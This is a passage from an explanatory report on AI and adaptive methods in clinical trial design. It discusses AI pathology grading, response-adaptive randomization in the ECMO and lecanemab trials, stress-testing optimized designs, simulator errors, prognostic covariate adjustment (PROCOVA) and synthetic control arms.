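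Pathologists have a limited role in grading slides with AIM-NASH. In the workflow EMA describes, a pathologist who differs from the software by one point still signs off its grade, and only a two-point difference sends the slide for another opinion. One-stage disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, and two-stage ones in less than 2%. But in many MASH trials, a one-stage improvement in fibrosis counts as a response, so the software's grade determines the result in most borderline cases. This needn't favour the drug, since the software has no information about who took it, but any systematic mistake will affect the whole trial. When several pathologists used AIM-NASH on the same slides, they agreed almost perfectly, partly because they all started from the same grade.

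### What a consistent score can't tell

Seventy-six pathologists marked features on AIM-NASH's training slides, and ten supplied the grades that its scoring models were trained to predict. The validation study also used a panel of pathologists as its reference. The evidence therefore shows that AIM-NASH grades biopsies much as experts do, only more consistently, but not that patients with better grades live longer or have a lower risk of liver failure.

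A 2015 study by Angulo and colleagues, which EMA cites, found that fibrosis was the only biopsy feature associated with patients' long-term outcomes. AIM-NASH improved accuracy on inflammation and ballooning, where the link to outcomes is weakest, and left it unchanged on fibrosis. Its greater consistency on fibrosis is still useful, but a sponsor looking for the most sensitive endpoint might now prefer the features that AI measures much better than people do.

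PathAI also used AIM-NASH, without a pathologist, to rescore finished trials. In FALCON 1, a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the drug's effect was statistically significant with the AI grades but not with the original pathologist's. In a trial of resmetirom, the AI grades weakened one result. They showed improvement in 41% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo (p = 0.03), while the central reader's grades showed 56% and 26% (p = 0.004). In a semaglutide trial, the lower doses looked less effective with the AI grades. The EMA found these changes reassuring because they went in both directions, which is fair evidence against a built-in bias towards drugs. But a sponsor that could choose between the two sets of grades after seeing both would have two chances at a positive result, so the protocol has to specify in advance which set will be used.

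### Digital endpoints

Wearable sensors can record how people move, sleep or scratch at home for weeks, whereas a clinic visit covers one afternoon. In 2023 European regulators accepted the speed of a patient's fastest strides, recorded by a device worn at the ankle, as a primary endpoint for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in patients who can still walk. This measure is close to something patients care about.

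Other signals are easier to change without helping patients. A drug that makes people drowsy could reduce night-time scratching in eczema without easing the itch. Missing data can also distort the result. Suppose a patient has equal numbers of good and bad days, walking 6,000 steps on good days and 2,000 on bad ones. The true average is 4,000, but if the patient leaves the device off on half of the bad days, the recorded average is about 4,670. A treatment that changed only how often people wore the device would therefore appear to change how far they walk.

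### Judging an endpoint that AI has built

A sponsor or reviewer could work through the following steps before relying on an AI-built endpoint in a confirmatory trial.

1. Name a fixed external outcome before the software sees any data, and specify when and how to measure it. For a MASH drug it could be liver failure, transplant or death, and for an early Alzheimer's drug, the loss of the ability to live independently. The optimizer must not be able to change this outcome or trade it away.
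2. Build the endpoint on one group of patients and test it on another, preferably from trials of different drugs. Compare it with the best existing endpoint. ADCOMS looks much better beside the ADAS-cog than beside the CDR-SB.
3. If AI also takes the measurement, check that it gives the same answer on repeated samples and different equipment, and that the treatment itself can't confuse it. Then lock the version and write it into the protocol.
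4. List the ways a drug could improve the endpoint without helping patients, and calculate the trial's chance of a positive result under each. In the recall example that chance was 67%, which should be enough to reject the composite or require a separate result on function.
5. Collect the randomized trials that measured both the endpoint and the external outcome, including trials of failed drugs, and check whether effects on one predict effects on the other. An association among individual patients is not enough.
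6. If those trials are too few, or the new drug works in a new way, follow both arms until enough external outcomes have occurred to test the endpoint directly. CAST settled the question with 89 deaths, though a drug with a smaller effect would need many more.

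## Changing treatment assignment during the trial

Sponsors choose the endpoint before the first patient enrols, but in some trials the odds of assignment to each arm change later. In response-adaptive randomization, a computer adjusts these odds according to the results so far, so a patient who joins late is more likely to get whichever treatment has been doing better. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) write in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that statisticians have studied the idea since the 1930s and still disagree about its usefulness, and that it is widely used in machine learning.

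### How the odds change

Computer scientists know this as a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull earns something and reveals a little about that machine, so the gambler has to divide pulls between the machine that looks best and others that might turn out better. In a trial, the treatments are the machines and each patient's outcome is the payout, or reward.

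Thompson sampling, one of the oldest rules, dates from 1933. It assigns the next patient to each treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that the treatment is best. Suppose 12 of 20 patients have recovered on a drug and 8 of 20 on the control. If every recovery rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the drug now has about an 89% chance of being better, so the next patient has about an 89% chance of getting it. The computer recalculates when that patient's result arrives.

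This is a large adjustment based on little evidence. If the drug had no effect and half of all patients recovered, one arm or the other would still lead by at least four recoveries in 27% of trials. Designers can make the adjustment smaller, for example by using the square roots of the two probabilities, which lowers the next patient's chance of getting the drug to 74%.

A bandit is the simplest case of reinforcement learning, the method FRAMM used to choose sites. Full reinforcement learning also covers decisions that affect later ones, such as adjusting a patient's dose every month.

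In either case the reward has to arrive quickly. If patients take a year to show a result and the trial fills in ten months, every patient will have been assigned before the first result arrives. An earlier measurement could be used instead, but it might be a poor surrogate for the final result. The rule also doesn't account for anything outside its reward, such as side effects. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, warns that a rule based on efficacy alone could leave too few patients on a treatment that works slightly less well but has a better balance of benefits and risks.

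### Participants now or patients later

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 30% to 20%. A trial of 400 people that gives the drug to half of them will have about 100 heart attacks. If it gives the drug to three quarters of them, it will have about 90, which is better for the people in the trial.

But the unequal trial measures the drug's effect less precisely, because it has only 100 controls. It would need about 570 people to match the equal trial's precision. If the equal trial takes 12 months to enrol, the unequal one takes about 17. With 1,000 patients a month outside the trial waiting for the drug, the five extra months result in about 500 more heart attacks.

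The comparison can reverse for a rare disease, where the trial may include most of the people who have it and few others are waiting for treatment. The conflict is also milder in a trial of several doses, because moving patients away from doses that don't work improves their care and assigns more of them to the doses the sponsor needs to learn about.

### The ECMO trial

In the 1970s, doctors began to treat newborns with severe lung failure with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) compared ECMO with conventional care, using a "randomized play-the-winner" rule to assign treatments.

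The rule works like drawing balls from an urn. In its simplest version, the urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a random draw determines the next baby's treatment. Each survival adds a ball for the treatment that baby received, and each death adds a ball for the other treatment. After one survival on ECMO and one death on conventional care, the urn holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, so the next baby has a 75% chance of ECMO.

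Of the twelve babies in the trial, eleven received ECMO and survived, and the one who received conventional care died. With an urn of this kind, the next baby would then have had a 93% chance of being assigned to ECMO.

The rule had served the participants well, but one death is a very weak basis for a comparison. It is compatible with any true survival rate on conventional care from 0 to 97.5%. Supporters of ECMO could cite years of records showing that 80% or more of such babies had died on conventional care. But in a second US trial, six of ten babies on conventional care survived, so the old figures were probably too pessimistic.

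Doctors still disagreed about the evidence, which led to the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996). In that trial, 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care. ECMO saved lives, as the 1985 result had suggested. If the first trial had included a dozen or so controls, it might have settled the question sooner and spared some of the babies in the later control arms, although British doctors were also considering ECMO's complexity and cost. The reward in the 1985 trial was based only on participants' survival, not on whether the results would convince other doctors.

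### A false benefit from a change over time

Even with plenty of controls, changing the odds of assignment to the drug can make an ineffective drug look beneficial. Suppose a drug has no effect, and patients' risk of a bad outcome falls from 30% in the first half of the trial to 20% in the second because ordinary care has improved. Halfway through, the drug happens to be ahead on the results available so far, so the computer moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1. The lead then disappears as the remaining first-half results come in.

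| | Bad outcomes on the drug | Bad outcomes on control |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Second half | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Whole trial | 60 of 250 (24%) | 40 of 150 (26.7%) |

The drug now appears to prevent 2.7 bad outcomes per 100 patients, but only because its arm has more people from the safer half of the trial.

In a trial of 400 patients, this raises the chance of a false positive in the drug's favour from the usual 2.5% to about 8%. A larger trial makes the problem worse, because it measures the false difference more precisely. With the same pattern and 4,000 patients, the chance is about 46%. FDA considers time trends perhaps the most concerning problem with response-adaptive randomization, and notes that they are likely in a rapidly evolving infectious disease.

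### Keeping the comparison fair

The simplest protection is a minimum share of patients for the control arm, because precision falls quickly as the arms become unequal. A two-arm trial with a 3:1 split gives about as much information as an equally split trial three quarters of its size. With a 9:1 split, that figure falls to 36%. A 25% minimum for the control arm therefore limits the loss of information to about a quarter.

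Stratifying the analysis by period removes the false benefit. In the table, the risks are identical within each half, so comparing the arms half by half and then combining the two results gives a difference of zero. This works because the assignment odds stayed constant within each half. If the computer updates them after every patient, no period has constant odds. A floor doesn't remove the false benefit, since the control arm in the example never fell below 25%.

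FDA describes one approach for confirmatory trials in which the assignment odds change at only one or a few interim analyses, and the final test combines the stages using weights fixed in the protocol.

Another option is a randomization-based test (FDA calls it a re-randomization test). Statisticians keep every patient's outcome and order of enrollment, assume that the drug made no difference, and rerun the assignment rule thousands of times. If the difference between groups in the real trial is larger than in nearly all the reruns, chance in assignment is unlikely to explain it. Any improvement in ordinary care over time is present in the reruns too, so it can't be mistaken for a drug effect. FDA cautions that an adaptive trial analysed this way may have less power than one with fixed assignment odds.

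Sponsors can check all of this before enrolment by simulating the trial with a drug that does nothing and counting the false positives. The simulations need to include a time trend in patients' risk, because the problem doesn't appear without one. FDA suggests that 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario may be needed, which would estimate a 2.5% error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about one point for 1,000 trials.

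### Lecanemab

The phase 2 trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab protected its control arm but still ended up unbalanced. According to *A randomized, double-blind, phase 2b proof-of-concept clinical trial* (Swanson, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the trial assigned the first 196 patients at fixed odds, 56 to placebo and 28 to each of five dosing schedules. A computer then updated the odds roughly every 50 patients. It used ADCOMS, the composite score from the previous section, to predict patients' decline at 12 months, and assigned more patients to schedules that were likely to be the simplest with at least 90% of the largest effect. Placebo's odds matched those of the leading schedule, so the control arm couldn't shrink as it had in the ECMO trial.

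Some patients on the highest dose then developed symptoms from swelling in the brain, and the risk was greatest in people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that also raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Before the 350th patient joined, a regulator asked that no more carriers, with one copy or two, start on that dose. About 70% of the participants were carriers. Investigators also took 25 carriers off the highest dose because they had been in the trial for less than six months.

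The revised algorithm kept the overall odds of assignment to each schedule but used different odds for carriers and non-carriers. Suppose 100 new patients include 70 carriers, and the algorithm assigns 30 patients to placebo, 20 to the highest dose and 50 to the other doses. If the placebo group has the same mix as the full 100, it gets 21 carriers and 9 non-carriers. If the highest dose then gets only non-carriers, 49 carriers and one non-carrier are left for the other doses. Every arm is the right size, but the proportion of carriers differs greatly between arms.

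| Arm | Patients assigned | APOE4 carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 247 | 71% |
| 2.5 mg/kg every two weeks | 52 | 73% |
| 5 mg/kg monthly | 51 | 77% |
| 5 mg/kg every two weeks | 92 | 91% |
| 10 mg/kg monthly | 253 | 89% |
| 10 mg/kg every two weeks (highest dose) | 161 | 30% |

The trial missed its target because the highest dose had only a 64% probability of slowing decline by at least 25% at 12 months, and the protocol required 80%. The sponsor, Eisai, drew more encouragement from the 18-month results, where the imbalance matters a good deal. One of its sensitivity analyses combined the two 10 mg/kg schedules, which brought the share of carriers to 66%, close to placebo's. (The paper calls this analysis post hoc in one sentence and pre-specified in the next.)

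| Slowing of decline at 18 months, compared with placebo | Highest dose alone | Both 10 mg/kg schedules |
|---|---|---|
| ADCOMS | 30% (p = 0.034) | 20% (p = 0.053) |
| ADAS-Cog14 | 47% (p = 0.017) | 22% (p = 0.154) |
| CDR-SB | 26% (p = 0.125) | 20% (p = 0.119) |

Swanson and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to the many patients on the monthly schedule, which they consider less effective. They may be right, but the dose and the genetic mix changed together in the analysis, so it can't separate the two explanations. The conventional analyses also adjusted for carrier status, which corrects for carriers declining at a different rate but not for the drug working better in one group than in the other.

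Evidence conflicts on whether carriers or noncarriers benefit more. Another of the sponsor's sensitivity analyses found that the highest dose slowed decline more in carriers, which would mean the imbalance made the drug look less effective than it was. However, that analysis included only 46 carriers on that dose. In the much larger phase 3 trial, Clarity AD, lecanemab was less effective in carriers and in women, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. Women made up 42% of the highest-dose group in phase 2 and 58% of the placebo group, so if the phase 3 pattern is real, both imbalances made the drug look more effective than it was.

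A follow-up paper, *Consistency of efficacy results across various clinical measures and statistical methods*, defended the phase 2 findings, but agreement between methods offers limited reassurance when all of them compare the same unbalanced groups. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, a more critical review, concludes that the genetic imbalance and the number of comparisons limit what the trial can show.

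The adaptive rule did find a useful dose. Clarity AD assigned 1,795 people in equal numbers to the highest dose or placebo, with no genetic restriction on dosing. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on the CDR-SB and those on placebo by 1.66. The regulator's restriction caused most of the phase 2 imbalance, and a trial with fixed assignment odds would have had the same problem if it had kept its arms at their planned sizes. But the algorithm's targets covered only the size of each arm, not its mix of patients.

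### Rules that software learns

The ECMO and lecanemab trials both used statistical algorithms that people had written in advance, not modern AI. In 2022 Kentaro Matsuura and colleagues proposed a newer approach, in which software learns the assignment rule by deep reinforcement learning on simulated dose-finding trials, with a reward for the trial's power or for picking the right dose. This reward gives no weight to participants' own outcomes, so its bias is the opposite of play-the-winner's. The learned rule also depends on the simulated patients. If carriers and non-carriers respond identically in the simulation, training does not reward keeping them balanced.

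Live trials of phone apps have already used reinforcement learning. In HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, a bandit algorithm decided several times a day whether to suggest a walk, and its reward was the number of steps the person took soon afterwards. Apps suit the method because results arrive within the hour and a bad decision does little harm. No confirmatory drug trial appears to have used reinforcement learning to assign patients to treatments. In the first section's simulation with SPRINT and IRIS data, the algorithm changed who entered the trial, not which treatment they got.

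### What the draft guidelines ask for

E20 would let sponsors use response-adaptive randomization in confirmatory trials if they specify the procedure in advance, justify it, control false positives and account for time trends. Sponsors also need to stay out of the randomization process once the trial is running, because anyone who sees the assignment probabilities change can guess which arm is ahead. The guideline discourages deterministic rules, such as repeating a treatment after each success and switching after each failure, because staff could predict the next assignment.

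Companies like much of the draft but object to having to justify an adaptive design at all. In comments to EMA, they argued that justifying an adaptive design takes more effort than justifying a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The time-trend example suggests that some extra effort is reasonable, at least for this kind of adaptation.

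The international council behind E20 endorsed the draft in June 2025, and FDA issued it for comment that September, marked "Not for implementation". The guideline the council adopted as final in June 2026 was a different one, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, which lists the next assembly for 17 and 18 November.

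Many adaptive rules, including lecanemab's, are Bayesian. They start from a prior, which describes what people believed before the trial, and update it with the data. E20's section on these methods is "not fully harmonized", meaning that the regulators have yet to agree on it. The US position is clearer from FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in January that is also not yet for implementation. It deals mainly with a trial's final analysis, and expresses a typical criterion for success as:

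Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts, and c is how sure the sponsor must be. For lecanemab, a was a 25% slowing of decline and c was 80%.

For complex adaptive designs, FDA says it may be appropriate to set a, the margin of benefit required, to zero in a trial meant to show that a drug beats its comparator, then use simulation to find a value of c, the probability required, that keeps the false positive rate at 2.5%. In the simplest case, with one dose, one analysis and a prior that favours neither outcome, c is 97.5%. Lecanemab's highest dose had a 97.6% probability of being better than placebo by any amount at 12 months, just above that threshold, but it was the best of five schedules in a trial with repeated interim analyses. If none of the five had worked, the chance that at least one would reach 97.5% could have been several times 2.5%,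 so a confirmatory trial with this design would need a higher value of c.

Sponsors can also use a sceptical prior, which treats large effects as unlikely and makes the analysis less sensitive to a lucky early lead. If the prior draws on outside evidence, FDA may agree to judge the final probability directly, without tying it to a 2.5% error rate. The sponsor then has to justify the prior and test what happens if it is wrong. For example, in the ECMO trial, a prior based on the old records would have put survival on conventional care at 20% or less, but six of the next ten babies given that care survived.

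## Testing an optimized design before enrolment

FDA expects sponsors to simulate an adaptive trial before it starts, and any design that an AI system has optimized needs a similar test. The six steps below use evidence other than the optimizer's own score, which can't serve as the test because the optimizer picked the design for its high score. The stopping rules in these steps are suggestions, not regulatory requirements, and a sponsor should write down its own rules before running the optimizer.

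For example, an AI system might search health records to design a heart failure trial, propose narrow eligibility criteria, and predict a hazard ratio of 0.70. Experts working separately might propose a simple design with wide criteria and an expected hazard ratio of 0.78. By the formula in the first section, the AI's design would need about 330 events and the experts' about 680.

### Hidden measures and new data

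In step 1, the sponsor fixes the aim by writing down the estimand and a few measures that stay out of the objective, with a minimum for each. Here, these measures could include the share of heart failure patients who could enter the trial, the share of participants aged 75 or older, and the chance of detecting a rare side effect. A score that rises while these measures get worse is a sign of failure. If the sponsor wanted at least 40% of heart failure patients to be eligible and the optimized criteria admit 25%, the design should not proceed.

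These measures are useful only while they stay hidden. A team that reruns the optimizer until a design passes has made them part of the objective. If each bad design has a 10% chance of passing by luck, ten independent reruns that all produce bad designs give a 65% chance that at least one will pass, so the sponsor should also limit the number of attempts.

Step 2 is to score the design on data from other hospitals, countries and years. The best-scoring of many candidate designs usually looks better than it is. Testing it on a random part of the original records, set aside beforehand, corrects only for luck, because both parts reflect the same hospitals' recording habits and treatment choices. Data from another country can reveal that the design depends on local care, and later data can reveal that treatment has changed.

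If the AI's criteria give a hazard ratio of 0.77 in the new data, the trial needs about 615 events instead of 330, and most of the saving is gone. The sponsor should drop the optimized design if it no longer clearly beats the plain design on data not used to build it.

### Simulating a trial that goes badly

In step 3, statisticians simulate the trial under assumptions unfavourable to the design. The table gives the power of two designs, each sized for 90% power at its own expected effect.

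| Assumption | AI's design, 330 events | Experts' design, 680 events |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as expected | 90% | 90% |
| The drug's effect is a quarter weaker (on the log scale) | 68% | 68% |
| The drug does nothing in patients who supply a third of the events | 58% | 58% |
| 20% of those assigned to the drug never take it | 70% | 71% |
| Ordinary care has improved, and a quarter fewer events occur | 80% | 80% |
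| The narrow criteria don't improve the effect, so the hazard ratio is 0.78 in both trials | 62% | 90% |

Problems can also occur together. With a weaker effect, missed pills and fewer events, the power of either design falls below 40%.

Besides missing a real effect, a trial can fail by producing a misleading success. In the third row, the drug does nothing for a large group of participants, but the AI's trial still has a 58% chance of a positive result. That group would supply about 110 events, and a typical confidence interval for its hazard ratio would run from 0.69 to 1.45, so the trial couldn't distinguish no effect in these patients from the full expected benefit.

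The simulations should also include a useless drug, with and without a change in patients' risk over time. A reasonable rule would stop a design if a useless drug succeeds more than 2.5% of the time, or if power falls below 65% under any single assumption the experts consider realistic. The sponsor can then enlarge the trial or choose another design.

The unfavourable assumptions in a stress test have to match how the design was optimized. In *AI‐driven patient selection can drastically reduce sample sizes*, Tam, Laurent and colleagues (2025) simulated Alzheimer's trials in which a model removed patients who seemed unlikely to decline. AMARANTH's subgroup result hinted that a drug may work better in patients who decline more slowly, so a stress test of this design should include a scenario in which the drug works least well in the patients the model keeps.

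Step 4 is to compare the optimized design with a plain one, which the experts should write without seeing the AI's proposal. Both designs should go through the same tests. In the table, a weaker drug or missed pills hurt the two designs about equally. Only the scenario in the last row affects them differently, because it removes the advantage that the AI system found in the records. If the data from step 2 can't rule out that scenario, the plain design is the safer choice, even though it needs twice as many events.

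A comparison can also show that nearly all of the gain comes from one change, such as dropping an unnecessary laboratory test. The experts can then add that change to their own design. The optimized design should not go ahead if its advantage appears only under the optimizer's assumptions.

### Loopholes and registration

In step 5, clinicians, statisticians and patients look for ways a drug could succeed in the trial without helping anyone. They need to see the objective, the chosen design and the best rejected designs. A clinician might notice that the control arm gets the lowest approved dose of the standard drug, which would make any competing drug look better. A statistician might see that follow-up ends at six months, when the benefit of similar drugs begins to fade. A patient might point out that the endpoint counts days in hospital but not the two days a week that the treatment requires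 at a clinic.

The statisticians can add each of these routes to the simulation. If a simulated drug often succeeds through one of these routes alone, and nobody can close that route, the design should not go ahead. Finding no loopholes is limited evidence that the design has none, because the expert reviewers in the experiment by Miao and colleagues passed most of the slanted analyses.

Step 6 is to register the design, the model version and the analysis plan before the first patient enrols. The entry should also include the objective, its weights and constraints, the data cut-off date, and the number of designs the system scored. A sponsor that wants to keep its software secret can publish a hash of the software file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

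Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, lists version control, independent testing and rules for updates among the requirements for clinical models. An independent statistician could rerun the registered version of the model, and enrolment should wait if the rerun does not reproduce the registered design. If the sponsor later changes the model or the criteria, the new design should go back to step 2. Even a design that passes all six steps still needs checks once patients enrol.

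### Optimizing against a simulator's errors

Many optimizers use a simulator to score designs, so they can favor designs that the simulator overrates, and more patient data may not solve this problem. For example, a simulator might score 1,000 possible designs and correctly predict a 60% chance of success for 990 of them. For the other 10, it might predict 90% when the true chance is 40%, perhaps because they involve a kind of patient missing from its data. The simulator's average error would be only half a percentage point, but an optimizer that maximizes predicted success would always choose one of those 10 designs, where the error is 50 points.

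Testing the optimized design in the simulator used to optimize it will repeat that simulator's mistakes. A second simulator, built by another team from other data, has a better chance of exposing them if the sponsor uses it only to judge the final design. Restricting the search to designs that resemble past trials also helps, though it may exclude some good designs.

The danger is greatest in fully simulated (in silico) trials, where one model generates the patients and another their outcomes. If the first generates patients whose risk of an event is 10% too high and the second overestimates their risk by another 10%, the simulation will produce 21% too many events. Yang considers these trials most useful today for early exploration and for planning phase 2 and 3 trials.

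A simulator can also predict trial results fairly well with little information about the drug. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, collected results from 7,207 completed trials and used models to predict the difference between the treatment and control arms. Each model made its predictions twice, once from the full description of the trial and once with the treatment hidden. For trials with yes-or-no outcomes and results posted from 2023 onwards, the table shows how much of the squared error each model removed compared with predicting the same average difference for every trial.

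| Model | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional machine-learning model trained on past trials | 30% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% |

The models kept most of their accuracy without information about the treatment, and the conventional model was more accurate without it. The models could predict much of the result from the disease, the endpoint and the type of control. An optimizer using such a simulator might therefore choose populations and endpoints in which drugs generally show large differences, whether or not the drug being tested helps.

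Koyun's test understates the models' knowledge of drugs, because the rest of the description often reveals the treatment. A language model identified the hidden drug's class 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 also used the treatment sensibly, since swapping the two arms reversed the direction of its prediction in 86% of comparisons. But a language model's training data may have included some of the results. In 217 comparisons from trials that ended after Llama's training cutoff, including the treatment reduced Llama's error by only 1% (confidence interval −10% to 12%), an estimate too imprecise to settle whether memorized results explain the earlier gain.

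These tests concern predictions, but a model that predicts results well might still propose bad designs. In a direct test, an AI system would propose designs, and researchers would run some of those trials and compare the results with those of trials that experts designed. Evidence of this kind is very weak. ClinicalReTrial's liraglutide redesign is a partial example because it resembled a later successful trial, but it is a single case that the developers chose. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence applications in clinical trial risk assessment* (Teodoro, Naderi and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 studies of models that predict trials' safety, efficacy or operational problems, and listed the limited number of prospective studies among the field's main weaknesses.

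### PROCOVA

Some uses of AI limit the damage that a wrong model can do. Prognostic covariate adjustment, which the company Unlearn.AI sells as PROCOVA, uses a model trained on past patients who received a placebo or standard care. The sponsor locks the model, then uses it to predict how each new participant would fare in the control arm. This prediction is often called the participant's digital twin. The trial still randomizes everyone and measures their real outcomes. The prediction enters the analysis as a covariate, a baseline characteristic that the statisticians adjust for:

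outcome = β₀ + τ × treatment + β₁ × prediction + error

Treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for control, and τ is the estimated effect of the drug. The adjustment explains some of the variation between patients, which makes τ more precise:

residual variance = original variance × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes within each arm. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the residual variance to 75, so a trial that needed 400 participants needs about 300.

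Randomization protects the result even if the model is bad. The predictions use only information from before treatment, so they are equally wrong in both arms on average. If the model is 2 points too pessimistic about everyone, β₀ absorbs the error and τ stays the same. If it is wrong only about older people, the error still affects both arms about equally, because they have about the same share of older people. If the predictions are useless, β₁ will be close to zero and the analysis will be much like an ordinary comparison of the two arms' averages.

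A bad model does reduce power if the sponsor relied on it to shrink the trial. In the example, 400 participants give 80% power to detect a difference of 2.8 points. If the sponsor enrols 300 and the correlation turns out to be 0.2 instead of 0.5, power falls to about 70%, while the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

PROCOVA's developers simulated trials of 500 people to test what happens when the past patients used to train the model differ from the trial's participants (Schuler, Walsh and colleagues, 2020, *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*). When the past patients were representative, adding the model's prediction to ordinary covariates cut the average squared error of the estimated effect from 0.051 to 0.017. When they weren't, adding it left the error almost unchanged, at 0.049 instead of 0.050, so the bad model did no harm.

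### How much PROCOVA saves

Schuler and colleagues also calculated that their model, with an expected correlation of 0.44, could have reduced an Alzheimer's trial of a fatty acid supplement from 402 participants to 321. But the most predictive single baseline measure, part of an ordinary memory and language test, had a correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the model reduces the number of participants needed by about 19%, compared with about 15% for that measure alone.

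The model added even less in a re-analysis of the trial's actual data. Without adjustment, the margin of error on the main cognitive scale was 2.02 points. Adjusting for 37 baseline measures, which doesn't require the model, reduced it to 1.72, and adding the model's prediction reduced it to 1.69.

Other evidence supports this. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (Shao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 50 trials with 29,094 participants. Adjusting for covariates reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes, and machine learning was no more precise than simple regression. But the models learned from each trial's own data, so this isn't a direct test of PROCOVA, which can learn from thousands of past patients. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of AI in dementia, reports that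 an independent and much simpler method, which matches participants to similar past patients, reduced the number of participants needed by about as much as digital twins did.

In AWARE, a trial of the Alzheimer's drug tilavonemab with 453 participants, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.305 on two scales. Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025), a team from the drug's sponsor, AbbVie, and from Unlearn.AI, put the possible reduction in participants at 5 to 10% in *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*. Unlearn's chief executive, Herne, cites 13% for the same trial in *real trials real impact q2 at unlearn*. Either reduction would be welcome in a large Alzheimer's trial, but both are well below the 20% in the developers' example.

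### EMA's opinion and later work

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepted the method for the main analysis of phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a cognitive scale. EMA agreed that, if the trial is large enough, the method gives unbiased estimates and controls false positives regardless of how well the model predicts.

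EMA was more cautious about using the method to shrink trials. It supported testing the model on data separate from the training data, and noted that changes in treatment can make old outcomes a poor guide to new ones. Sponsors can also multiply the expected correlation by a factor λ when planning the trial's size. Under the developer's rules of thumb, λ is close to 1 after extensive testing on outside data, and might be 0.5 if the developer built and tested the model on the same data. For the model with a correlation of 0.44, a λ of 0.5 lowers the planned reduction in trial size from 19% to about 5%.

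The trial must also be large enough for its other purposes, such as finding side effects and estimating the effect in important subgroups. An optimizer that uses PROCOVA only to minimize the number of participants could make the trial too small for these purposes, even though its estimate of the average effect would be valid. EMA declined to qualify a general procedure for building the models. It also objected that the developer's demonstration excluded patients who dropped out, which would not be acceptable in a real submission.

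According to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, FDA's 2023 guidance on covariates allows locked prognostic scores if sponsors specify them before unblinding. Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of endpoint. *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) covers outcomes measured at several visits. In its case study, researchers could remove up to 15.3% of participants at random and still get the same results. EMA lists a 2025 request for advice on using machine-learning predictions with this version. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) extends the method to hazard ratios, which the 2022 opinion did not cover.

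### Synthetic control arms

A sponsor can use the same kind of model to replace the control arm altogether. Everyone gets the drug, and the estimated effect is the average difference between participants' real outcomes and their predicted outcomes without it. This is a synthetic control arm, one type of external control, which is a comparison group from outside the trial. It needs fewer participants and nobody gets a placebo, which can matter a great deal in a rare or fatal disease. But any average error in the predictions goes straight into the result:

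estimated effect = true effect + (average true control outcome − average predicted control outcome)

For example, suppose a model trained on old records predicts that patients will worsen by 5 points in a year, but ordinary care has since improved and they would now worsen by only 3. A useless drug will appear to prevent 2 points of decline. With 200 participants and a standard deviation of 10, the chance of a false positive in the drug's favour is about 81%, instead of 2.5%. As with the time trend in the previous section, enrolling more people raises that chance. In a randomized trial with PROCOVA, the same 2-point error would cause no bias.

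Such errors can be large. The old ECMO records probably made conventional care look deadlier than it was, and a control arm based on them could have made a useless treatment appear to save 40 babies in every 100.

Yang points out that the size of the bias can't be determined from the trial's own data without concurrent controls. Good predictions on held-out historical patients don't establish its size either, because today's patients may differ from all of them. The model also has to match the estimand. If it learned from patients who stayed on their treatment, it can't provide the control outcome for a trial that analyzes everyone, including those who stop.

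A compromise is to randomize a small control group and supplement it with predictions. The real controls provide a rough check on the model. With 50 controls and the same standard deviation, the margin of error on their average outcome is about 2.8 points, so the trial could easily miss a 2-point error in the predictions.

*Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) also warns that naive use of machine-learning predictions can bias the estimated effect. It says that most single-arm trials today either build no formal synthetic control or rely mainly on propensity scores. *Causal inference and digital twins* says regulators are still evaluating fully synthetic control arms.

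A sponsor considering a design without a randomized control arm can add a test to step 3. The sponsor runs the locked model on the control arms of several recent trials that were not used to develop it, and records the difference between the average predicted and average observed outcomes in each. If the drug is expected to help by 3 points and the model was off by 2 or more in several of those trials, the design should keep a randomized control arm.

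## Monitoring who enrols and applying the result to other patients

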